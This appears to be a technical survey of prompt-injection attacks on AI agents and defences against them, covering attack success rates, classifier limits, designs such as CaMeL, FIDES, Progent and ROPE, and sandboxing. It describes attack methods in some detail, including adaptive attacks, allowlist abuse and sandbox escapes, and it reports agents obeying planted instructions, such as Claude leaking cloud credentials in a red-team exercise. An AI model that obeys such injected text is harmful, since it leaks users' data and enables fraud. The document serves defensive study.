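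Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern, according to figures in VentureBeat. In a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6 per cent of attackers had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, almost 100 per cent would have succeeded by then. Safeguards reduced the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1 per cent. In a coding environment the same model resisted all 200 attempts, so a result from one setting may be a poor guide to results in another.

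Such tests are easy to confuse. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the 4.7, 33.6 and 63.0 per cent figures to Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack program, on coding tasks. But in that test Anthropic reported much lower rates for Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, 0.3 per cent at one attempt and 10.0 per cent at 200.

### Zero successes in 720 attempts

The best results so far come from a test that Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic in July 2026. It covered Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are both coding agents. The testers wrote 72 scenarios with planted instructions and ran each one ten times. Anthropic did not see the scenarios. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud.

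| Model | Mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Auto mode | 0% (0 of 720) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Auto mode | 0% (0 of 720) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% (0 of 720) |
| Latest Claude models, average | No added safeguards | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

If the 720 runs were independent, the upper bound on each Claude model's success rate would be about 0.4 per cent by the 3/n rule. But if the outcome depended entirely on the scenario, each model would have only 72 independent results, and the bound would be about 4 per cent. The correct bound is probably between the two.

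Either bound applies only to attacks like these, which Trajectory Labs had optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. The zeros show that attacks tuned to that model no longer work on its successors in auto mode, which is useful to know because attackers reuse what worked before. But this was close to a static test for the newer models, and attacks developed against Opus 5 itself might do much better.

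The test also provides little evidence about input checks. Auto mode combines an injection classifier with a second classifier that reviews the agent's actions, so the result can't be credited to either one. More importantly, the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, which left the classifiers almost nothing to stop. Without added safeguards, the average attack success rate was already 0.09 per cent, which would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts across three models.

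The comparison between the two companies needs some caution. Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the protections in the companies' own browser products. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, which could change OpenAI's figure. The attacks came from work on an older Claude model, so Anthropic may have already trained its newer models against similar attacks.

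### A stronger attacker

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results against a new version of Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, once without Anthropic's injection classifiers and once with them. The table gives the results with the models' extended reasoning on.

| Model | Successful attempts, no classifier | Successful attempts, with classifier | Scenarios broken, no classifier | Scenarios broken, with classifier |
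|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

For Opus 5, the classifiers cut the share of successful attempts to a fifth, but the attacker still broke every scenario within 200 tries. Such a classifier therefore helps a lot if the attacker has only one chance, but hardly at all if the attacker can keep trying. The benefit also varies by model. Sonnet 5 resisted most attacks without a classifier, and adding one made little difference.

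Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios that it used for the evaluation, and Anthropic regards the evaluation as a stress test rather than an estimate of risk in real use. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and they may be detected after many failed attempts.

Comparing the two versions of Shade also helps to explain the hard cases in the Opus 4.5 results. With classifiers on, 2.05 per cent of the older version's attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If attempts were independent, 200 tries per scenario would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but the older version broke only 18. The stronger version broke 36, so at least half of the scenarios that withstood the older version were safe only from a weaker attacker.

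Another of Anthropic's controls made the results worse. When a separate classifier suspects someone is misusing Fable 5.1 for hacking, the system sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test without injection classifiers, about 64 per cent of requests went to the older model, and all the successful attacks were among them. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This suggests the new model is more robust, though the requests it answered may have contained easier attacks. The distinction doesn't matter to users, because they get the whole system, including the older model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

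Attacks succeeded much less often in other settings. When agents operated a computer through its graphical interface, an earlier version of the attacker succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, with or without injection classifiers. On a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1 per cent with one attempt and 1.0 per cent with fifteen. Against the best model from another developer, it was 9.2 per cent with fifteen. The benchmark attacks were fixed in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the coding test of how a model would withstand a determined attacker.

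### What input checks are worth

Sceptics point out that attackers can keep trying. Willison read the Opus 4.5 results as showing that one attempt in twenty still works, and that an attacker who makes ten attempts has a one-in-three chance of success. He doubts that training models to resist injection is the right approach, and wants developers to design applications assuming that a motivated attacker will get through. Narisetty and colleagues argue that defences inside the model or on its input can reduce the number of incidents but can't guarantee a limit. They quote OpenAI's statement that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

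Reported success rates for prompt injection have fallen quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that the attack success rate on Gray Swan's general benchmark was 2.0 per cent after fifteen attempts. After about two months of further testing, the September system card put the rate on the general benchmark at 4.8 per cent, which makes "solved" look premature, although nine scenarios and 670 attacks had been added and Anthropic had changed how it ran the test. The new rate is still far below the 33.6 per cent recorded for Opus 4.5 after ten attempts on an earlier benchmark.

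Each reading is right for a different kind of attacker. Someone who sends a single email and never learns the result faces the single-attempt rate, and a classifier that stops four in five of these attacks is well worth having. Someone who can try hundreds of times faces something closer to the scenario rate, which the classifiers hardly changed in the September test. If each attempt has an 18 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 45 per cent chance of succeeding within three attempts and is almost certain to succeed within fifty. Limiting the number of attempts therefore makes the same classifier much more useful. A company can do this by blocking a sender after a few alerts, though the block works only until the attacker changes address.

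An attacker can get around such limits by sending one message to many people. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes and so gets a thousand attempts, though each company sees only one. If all the inboxes use the same model, the attempts won't be independent, so the message may work on almost all of them or almost none.

Most input checks add little to the running cost; marking the input and repeating the request, for example, add only a few tokens. In Wang and colleagues' tests of eight defences, those that worked on the text were efficient but not robust, while some that controlled execution tripled the running cost. The main drawback of a classifier is that it blocks some legitimate mail. It makes sense to use these checks where that is tolerable, but not to give an agent more permissions because of them.

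The mail assistant's text filter is still worth having alongside the recipient limit because it reduces the number of misleading summaries, which the limit does not prevent.

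## Keeping untrusted text from directing the agent

Marks, classifiers and special training make a model less likely to follow a planted instruction. Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow one anyway, and to build the surrounding software so that outside text can't determine the agent's actions. Database programmers dealt with a similar problem this way.

### What ended SQL injection, and why language is harder

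A shop's website might look up a customer's orders by joining the name a visitor types to the text of a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead can then change what the database does. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language the commands are written in. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he named prompt injection after it because both attacks exploit the joining of trusted and untrusted text.

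Parameterised queries ended the confusion for programs that use them. The developer sends the database a command with a gap in it:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command before it receives the name. It then treats whatever the visitor types as a value, so a fragment of a command is just a name that matches no customer, and the database doesn't have to recognise the attack. Narisetty and colleagues list other faults of this kind that programmers fixed through structure rather than detection. In a buffer overflow, for example, an attacker's data spills into memory that controls the program, and part of the fix was to stop the processor from running anything stored as data.

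Parameterised queries work because SQL's grammar lets the database separate commands from values, but natural language has no such grammar. "Pay the attached invoice" is an instruction when an employee types it, and information when it appears in a letter the assistant is summarising. Training also teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably taught models to separate instructions from information. For this reason, David C warns against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the resulting advice to focus on reducing the impact of prompt injection.

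Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, prove that the separation has to come from outside the model. Suppose two reports use identical words to ask for a change to a customer's record, but one was written by a manager with the right to change records and the other by an outsider. A deterministic defence that uses only the user's request and the model's input has to treat both reports the same way, so it either lets the outsider alter the record or blocks the manager. The wording doesn't show who wrote each report, but a file system or mail server may record it.

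The harness could add the author's name to the model's input, but the defence would again depend on the model using it correctly. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that records of authorship and permission can't determine which of several permitted actions will complete the task, so the agent still needs a model to choose.

### One model plans and another reads

Willison proposed the two-model design, also known as the dual LLM pattern, in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can request tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, the orchestrator, passes values between them. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of today's supplier mail, to be sent to the head of accounts:

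1. The privileged model reads the request and plans three steps: fetch the mail, have it summarised, send the summary.
2. The orchestrator fetches the mail and stores it under a name such as `$mail`. The privileged model receives the name but not the contents.
3. The orchestrator passes the contents to the quarantined model, which writes a summary. A planted instruction can distort the summary, but this model has no means of sending anything.
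4. The orchestrator stores the summary as `$summary`, which the privileged model can't read either.
5. The privileged model asks the mail tool to send `$summary` to the head of accounts. The orchestrator inserts the text only when it makes the call.

A supplier's email can make the summary wrong or empty, but it can't add a recipient or a second message. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a machine-checked analysis of designs like this. If the plan is fixed, an injection can't add a call and can affect the run only through the values the plan uses.

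Those values can still do serious harm. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives an example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, adding that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The quarantined model has to find the address in the notes. If an attacker has put a different address there, the plan runs as intended but sends a company document to the attacker. Willison accepts that this is a flaw in his design.

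### CaMeL: a plan with labelled values

CaMeL, the DeepMind paper's system, keeps the two models and adds a check on the values. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter attaches a label, called a capability, to every value to record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a policy as a function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

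For the request about Bob, the program might look like this:

```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting")
title   = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
file    = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

`ask_reader` calls the quarantined model. Suppose everyone at the meeting can edit the notes, including a guest from another company. Suppose also that the policy for `send_email` has two conditions. The address must come from the user's request or be in the company's address book, and the recipient must be allowed to read the attachment. If either condition fails, the system asks the user.

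| Value | Where the label says it came from | What the guest could do to it |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A file the guest can edit | Rewrite it |
| `title` | Derived from `notes` | Name a different document |
| `address` | Derived from `notes` | Substitute another address |
| `file` | The company's drive, chosen by `title` | Change which file the program fetches |

If nobody has tampered with the notes, the program finds Bob's real address. That address matches the address book and Bob is allowed to read the file, so the message goes out.

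Suppose the guest has replaced Bob's address with their own. The program is still correct, and the quarantined model correctly extracts the address in the notes. But the address is labeled as coming from a file the guest could edit, and it isn't in the address book. The interpreter therefore stops the call and prompts the user, without relying on either model to detect the attack.

The guest could also change the document's title instead of the address, so that Bob receives a different file. The policy blocks this if Bob isn't allowed to read that file, but if he is allowed to read both, he gets the wrong one. CaMeL therefore depends on how well its policies distinguish harmful calls from harmless ones, and it doesn't try to prevent misleading text.

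According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, against 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Some of the added expense may be avoidable, because extracting an address is easier than planning and a smaller model can do it. Willison points out that this model could run on the user's own computer, which would keep the mail from the company that supplies the planning model.

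Two systems from autumn 2026 build on CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* checks the plan, including the order of its steps, before any of it runs. A company could use it to require, for example, that approval always comes before payment. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to several agents working together, where an instruction planted in a database can pass from the agent that reads it to another.

### FIDES: labels on everything the model reads

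CaMeL's planning model writes its program before the mail is read, so CaMeL has difficulty with tasks where the next step depends on what the mail contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one step at a time. FIDES gives all data an integrity label, which records whether an untrusted person could have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it.

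When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is. Only people who may read both pieces may read the result. For example, if Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

The model's context also has a label, which combines the labels of everything in it. The software gives the same label to whatever the model writes, because it can't tell which parts of the context influenced the output. Before a tool call, the software can then enforce two rules:

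- An action with consequences may go ahead only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.
- Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

The second rule limits what an injection can leak but doesn't prevent the injection. The first rule is stricter, because a single outside email in the context makes every later action untrusted. When Costa and colleagues applied such rules to an ordinary agent based on GPT-4o, its average completion rate across AgentDojo's four environments fell from 84 to 42 per cent.

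FIDES reduces this loss by hiding data selectively. If part of a tool result would make the context untrusted or more confidential, the software stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The context stays trusted, and the model can still pass the variable to a tool. A company can then require a message to have a trusted recipient while allowing its body to contain text from the web.

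Sometimes the model has to know what a variable contains. If a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting, the agent can ask a quarantined model whether any of them does and restrict the answer to yes or no. An attacker who controls the emails then controls one bit, and a choice among n options would give them at most log₂ n bits. They may be able to trigger an unwanted calendar entry, but one bit is too little to carry a new instruction. The company decides for each tool whether it can accept that much influence.

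In the benchmark, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without the rules, and none against FIDES with them. Costa and colleagues labeled as untrusted every data field that any of these attacks used. This was a fair way to test whether the software enforces labels, but a company has to assign its labels without knowing where attacks will come from, so the zero is less informative about how well FIDES would work in practice.

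With the rules on, FIDES completed 50 per cent of tasks on average, 8 percentage points more than the ordinary agent under the same rules. The lead grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger model. Many of the failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid.

Trusted data doesn't guarantee a sound decision, however. One task told the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions because outsiders could have written them. The model looked only at the amounts, decided a large one was suspicious and changed the password. The rules allowed this because the amounts were trusted.

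### Progent: rules for each tool call

To use CaMeL or FIDES, a company has to replace the part of the agent that plans its work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can be added to an existing agent because it sits between the agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls according to the tool's name and arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an error message explaining why, so it can continue with the rest of the task.

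A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. Since planted text can influence these proposals, a solver (a program that checks logical statements) compares each new policy P′ with the old policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the solver tests whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy takes effect at once if it adds no permissions. Otherwise it needs approval, which can come from a person or a setting chosen in advance.

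Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from a colleague. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One item on the list is to send a summary of recent mail over Slack, so the policy model proposes allowing three more tools, which requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy model restricts messages to that name, which needs no approval because it only narrows the policy. One of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction leads the policy model to propose allowing the forwarding, the solver detects the new permission and the approver can refuse it.

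In static tests, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, another benchmark. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the results mainly measure how well GPT-4o writes rules. The first policy, without updates, already reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate was zero. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so this review might not take much time.

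Progent checks an argument's value but not its origin. If a task requires a rule that allows email to any address, Progent can't distinguish Bob's address from the attacker's. Narisetty and colleagues consider it an open question whether an add-on of this kind could track origins, because it has access only to the tools' inputs and outputs, not to how the model turned a stranger's text into an argument.

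### Six patterns for narrower agents

An agent with a narrow job may not need labels or a solver. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs meant to keep untrusted text from triggering a harmful action once an agent has read it. They include the two-model design and CaMeL.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or still lets through |
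|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't react to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading outside text | The plan can't change; planted text can still alter the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Detail is lost; a document can still get itself wrongly classified |
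| Two models | The planner handles untrusted values only by name | The planner can't react to the contents; an attacker may choose a value |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, and the software runs it on the untrusted data | Unforeseen steps fail; planted text can still alter contents |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | The answer can't use details from the message |

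The last pattern protects against the user rather than a third party. For example, a customer may ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and instruct it to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the software then deletes the customer's message, so the instruction is gone when the model writes the quote.

Map-reduce works well for a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. If a separate model reads each CV and returns only a number, hidden text in one CV can raise that candidate's score, but it can't lower anyone else's or trigger an email. The recruiter can no longer have one model compare two candidates directly, but that seems a minor loss for most screening.

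### Attackers who adapt

Nearly all the results so far come from static tests. Many input checks also looked effective in static tests until attackers adapted to them. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an adaptive attack. Their planted text described the harmful action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised, to get the policy model to allow it. Each figure in the table is an average over three runs.

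| | Undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent did well, but the test was mild. Narisetty and colleagues used a single attack template, only eight user tasks from each environment, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that served as both the agent and the policy writer. The adaptive attack's polite wording, meant to persuade the policy model, probably also made the agent less likely to obey, which would explain why this attack did worse than the standard one. The office tasks don't measure Progent's effect, because the model ignored the planted text there even without a defence. Excluding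 those tasks, the three mean attack success rates are about 39, 6 and 4 per cent. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task in this test.

*AutoDojo* (2026) introduced a stronger attack, a program that repeatedly rewrites each planted instruction in response to how the defended agent behaves. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran it against several defences on a harder benchmark, AgentDyn. It succeeded against Progent more than 12 per cent of the time with two of the three agent models they tested. Against DRIFT, which uses a model to check whether each action fits the expected course of the task, it raised the attack's success rate from 7.1 to 28.5 per cent with one of the agent models.

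Both defences consult a model during the run, and an attacker can try to manipulate that model. A deterministic check at the end can't compensate for a bad rule. *AutoDojo* also cautions that its measured attack success rates are lower bounds when the attack was tuned against a different auxiliary model from the one in use.

### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

AgentDyn's tasks often require the agent to change its plan as it works. When not under attack, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7 per cent of them with no defence, 18.3 per cent with DRIFT and 6.7 per cent with Progent. With CaMeL, agents completed none of the tasks on any of the four models Ma and colleagues tried. An agent with CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks on AgentDojo, but it used a stronger model, o3, and more of AgentDojo's tasks suit a fixed plan. By Costa and colleagues' count, an agent can choose its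 actions without reading the data first in 95 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks and 90 per cent of its travel tasks.

ROPE, the system that Ma and colleagues propose, leaves the agent free to choose its steps and checks only where sensitive values come from, such as the recipient of a payment. It accepts three kinds of source:

- the user's request
- a source that the user named and the platform can authenticate, such as the verified sender of an email
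- protected records, such as the bank's own log of past payments

Before the task starts, a model that is given only trusted text specifies which of these sources each value may come from. When the agent makes a call, ordinary software checks that the exact value appears in a source allowed for it. Rewording the planted text does not change the result of this check for a given value.

With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 36.7 per cent of AgentDyn's tasks, and 0.3 per cent of static attacks succeeded. AutoDojo's attacks raised the success rate only slightly. People who worked on ROPE also helped to build AgentDyn, AutoDojo and DRIFT, so an independent comparison would be useful.

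Ma and colleagues examined all 51 static attacks that succeeded against ROPE across both benchmarks and all models. In 23 cases, the agent only recommended a hotel that the attacker was promoting, which involved no tool call. In 21 cases, the agent sent the attacker's content, such as a phishing link, to a recipient the user had chosen. In the remaining seven, the user had left a sensitive value to be set entirely by text that the attacker could write.

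That last situation also accounts for most of the harmless tasks that ROPE blocks. In one test, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill according to the instructions on the bill. ROPE refused the payment because the account number appeared only on the bill. The software could not distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one, for which refusal would be correct.

Other late-2026 results depend heavily on where the rules apply. *INFUSE* (2026) tested simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent that checked an agent's shell commands, with five models and 200 attack cases for each, and found no measurable gain in security. This suggests that the full systems are hard to transfer, but it doesn't count against the systems themselves. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that CaMeL and FIDES rely on tools whose names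 and arguments reveal what they do. Mouse clicks don't reveal this, so a rule about them would mean very little. For browser agents, the paper describes ceLLMate, which checks the resulting web requests instead.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had better results by checking each call immediately before it runs, when the software has the exact arguments and a record of what the agent has already read. Across eight benchmarks, it had the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate in 76 of 79 comparisons and reduced task completion by at most three percentage points. An adaptive search failed on all 30 of its targets, which puts an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the search's success rate if the targets were independent. However, the tested version could restore some calls that one of its checks had blocked, so the formal guarantee doesn't fully cover it.

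### Wrong labels and hidden channels

All the systems that track origins depend on correct initial labels. Pasted text and tool results that mix sources can both cause wrong labels. An order history, for example, contains order numbers from the shop's own system and product descriptions from sellers. ROPE treats as trusted only the fields that the tool's documentation identifies as the user's own data, and nothing in the result if the documentation doesn't separate them. Someone has to work this out for every tool, and a mistake undermines the later checks without triggering an alarm.

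Information can also leak without appearing in any message. Suppose a plan says to open a certain web page only if a confidential contract mentions redundancies. The request for the page contains nothing secret, but if it arrives, whoever runs the website can tell that the contract mentions them. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL's designers analysed such leaks, including some through error messages or timing. In CaMeL's strict mode, the interpreter labels everything that depends on the condition, so the policy can block the request. The interpreter also gives programs no access to a clock.

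FIDES doesn't cover such indirect leaks. Costa and colleagues judged that preventing them would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could then use hardly any tools whose effects outsiders can see. This is a reasonable choice for most companies, since one decision by the agent reveals very little, but an attacker who can trigger many runs could collect more.

Some channels lie outside the agent's software. *PolicySniff* describes an observer who runs programs on the same graphics processor as the agent's model. The observer can infer which policy the model has in its cache by measuring their own programs while the model works. The attack needs no planted text or tool call, so checks on tool calls can't detect it.

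### Who writes the policies

Willison's main worry about CaMeL is that people have to write and maintain its policies. He has worked on application security for two decades and still finds such rules hard to get right. *SPA* (2026) similarly contrasts a uniform rule about labels, which gives one guarantee for the whole system, with separate policies for each tool, which can express more but depend on the skill of the people who write them.

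The right permissions also change with the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks an agent to comment on one issue in a software project. The agent needs write access to a single comment box. If the developer then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but by then its context contains text that strangers wrote. Clearing the context would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

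Having a model write the rules saves work, but some models write rules that let more attacks through. ROPE starts from human-reviewed default rules, which its planning model can adjust for each task. Over 60 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 loosened two rules and 0.3 per cent of attacks succeeded, while Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67 and 5.8 per cent succeeded. When Ma and colleagues ignored every change that loosened a default, no attack succeeded with any planning model, but the cheaper models completed only 15 to 18 per cent of tasks.

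Conflux uses the permissions a company already has instead of separate policies. It allows an action only if everyone whose text influenced it has the right to perform it. If Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record from a report that Ben wrote, both of them need the right to update it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have so far run Conflux on AgentDojo only with tasks that read data, so its effect on real actions is untested. The rule is better suited to text from colleagues who share a system than to mail from outsiders. A supplier has no right to make payments from the company's account, so a strict reading of the rule would stop the agent from paying any invoice whose details came from the supplier.

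The usual solution is to ask the user to approve the action, as CaMeL does with an unknown address. But users may approve requests carelessly, and an attacker can make a false address look plausible. A company can avoid many of these requests by keeping important values in a trusted source. If the accounts team checks each supplier's bank details once and enters them in a protected record, the agent can take the invoice number from the email and the account number from the record. A forged invoice could still make the company pay a supplier the wrong amount, but the money would go to an account that someone has checked.

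## Limiting what running code can reach

Rules about tool calls are much weaker once an agent can write and run programs, because a single call to run a program may read files, open network connections and start other programs. Suppose a company wants its mail assistant to compare suppliers' spreadsheets with its own orders. The assistant writes a short program for each comparison, and nobody can list in advance what those programs will do. The company can still limit what the programs can reach by running them in a sandbox.

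Sandboxes are useful for code that may come from an untrustworthy source (Krzyzanowski, 2020, *Application Sandboxing*). This includes an agent's code whenever a stranger's text may have influenced it. Without a sandbox, a coding agent's command-line tools run with all of its user's permissions (NVIDIA, *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*).

Some products instead list commands that the agent may run without asking. Willison (2026) describes an agent whose list included a harmless-looking command for displaying files, which an attacker could use, through planted text, to run their own program. He prefers to assume that any command can do anything its process has permission to do, and to set those permissions outside the agent.

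### What each boundary shares with the host

Programs access files, memory and the network through the kernel, the central part of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host computer's kernel and other software the code inside can still use. This matters because a flaw in any shared part may let that code escape.

A **process sandbox** runs the code as an ordinary process on the host, and the kernel checks each of its requests against a set of rules. For example, the rules might let a program that compares two spreadsheets read both files and write one result. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this setup for Claude Code, which uses sandboxing tools for macOS and Linux.

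A **container** gives code its own file system and process list, so it doesn't see the host's, but the code still runs on the host's kernel. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes that "containers don't contain", because kernel flaws let code out. Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a container with gVisor, a program that handles most of the code's requests itself and passes far fewer to the host's kernel.

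A **virtual machine** (VM) has its own kernel, and the processor keeps its memory separate from the host's. *Minimal Is No Longer Enough*, from Edera, a company that sells isolation software, explains that an attack on the kernel inside a VM affects only that VM. But the host still runs the software that manages the VM and imitates devices such as disks and network cards. A **microVM**, such as Firecracker, imitates very few devices, which leaves less software to attack.

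| Boundary | What the code still shares with the host | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and any files the rules allow | Claude Code on a developer's computer |
| Container | The kernel | OpenAI's research tests before July 2026 |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor, and the kernel functions it uses | Code that claude.ai runs |
| Virtual machine | VM software, imitated devices and hardware | Claude Cowork, an agent for office work |
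| MicroVM | The same, with far fewer imitated devices | Claude Code on the web |

Controls inside a VM may fail if code running there takes over the VM's kernel. Claude Cowork's VM has six main isolation mechanisms, but Anthropic says only two would still work after such a takeover, because software outside the VM enforces them.

Reliability and security also depend on which parts of the agent run inside the VM. Anthropic first ran Cowork's entire agent there, so the product stopped working whenever the VM failed to start. Anthropic then moved the loop that calls the model outside the VM and kept code execution inside, so the agent can now help diagnose the fault. Anthropic considers the loss of security small because the VM still restricts the code. Willison released three sandbox servers with the same arrangement in November 2026.

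However, Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the VM. These are programs that connect the agent to other software on the user's computer, such as a database. They now run like any other program the user installs, without the VM's limits. A company therefore has to decide separately which servers to allow.

### File limits and network limits

The simplest file limit is to give the sandbox only the folder that the task needs. Cowork offers three kinds of access to a folder: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. The last suits an agent that might misread a request to tidy up and try to delete files. The software must follow any link to its real destination before checking permission, because a link in an approved folder can lead to a file elsewhere.

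The limits also have to apply from the start. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a downloaded project run its own code in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait to read a project's settings until the user has agreed.

A network limit usually blocks all connections except those to specifically allowed destinations. Holloran (2026), in *Sandboxing Coding Agents*, argues that an agent needs both file and network isolation because code can use a gap in either one to get around the other.

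If the company blocks the network but sets no file limits, a comparison program can't send anything out. It can still read the whole drive and change files outside its own folder, including a script that runs whenever the computer starts. At the next startup, the changed script runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

Suppose the company limits the program's file access but not its network access. The program can read only two spreadsheets, but it can send both to anyone. It can also contact other computers on the company's network, and some of those may hold the files the limit was supposed to protect.

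An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 illustrates why input checks can't replace these limits. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Most of it read like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs, though all the runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such tricks work in general. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that looks for conflicts with the user's wishes would have found none. Either a network rule that blocked the upload or a file rule that blocked access to the credentials would have stopped the leak.

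The two limits together still leave a gap. In research by the company Pillar Security, an agent wrote a file inside its sandbox, and a trusted program outside later ran a command from that file (Miner, 2026, *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*).

### What an allowlist permits

A network allowlist is a list of approved destinations. The sandbox sends its traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against the list and blocks traffic to any that aren't on it. A coding agent's list might contain the company's code server and a public registry of software packages.

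Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's service, which the product can't work without. An outside researcher showed that planted instructions could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy let the files through because the destination was approved. Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but now treats every entry as permission to use every function available at that address.

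Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that checks requests to Anthropic's service and accepts only those carrying the session's own access token. The proxy runs inside the VM because a request from Cowork looks the same to Anthropic's servers as one from any other customer. Code that took over the VM's kernel could presumably interfere with the proxy.

Before adding an address to the allowlist, a company needs to know whether outsiders can have accounts on the server, whether code can store data there, and whether the server will contact other addresses on request. Data can leave through a server that allows any of these, even if the server looks safe.

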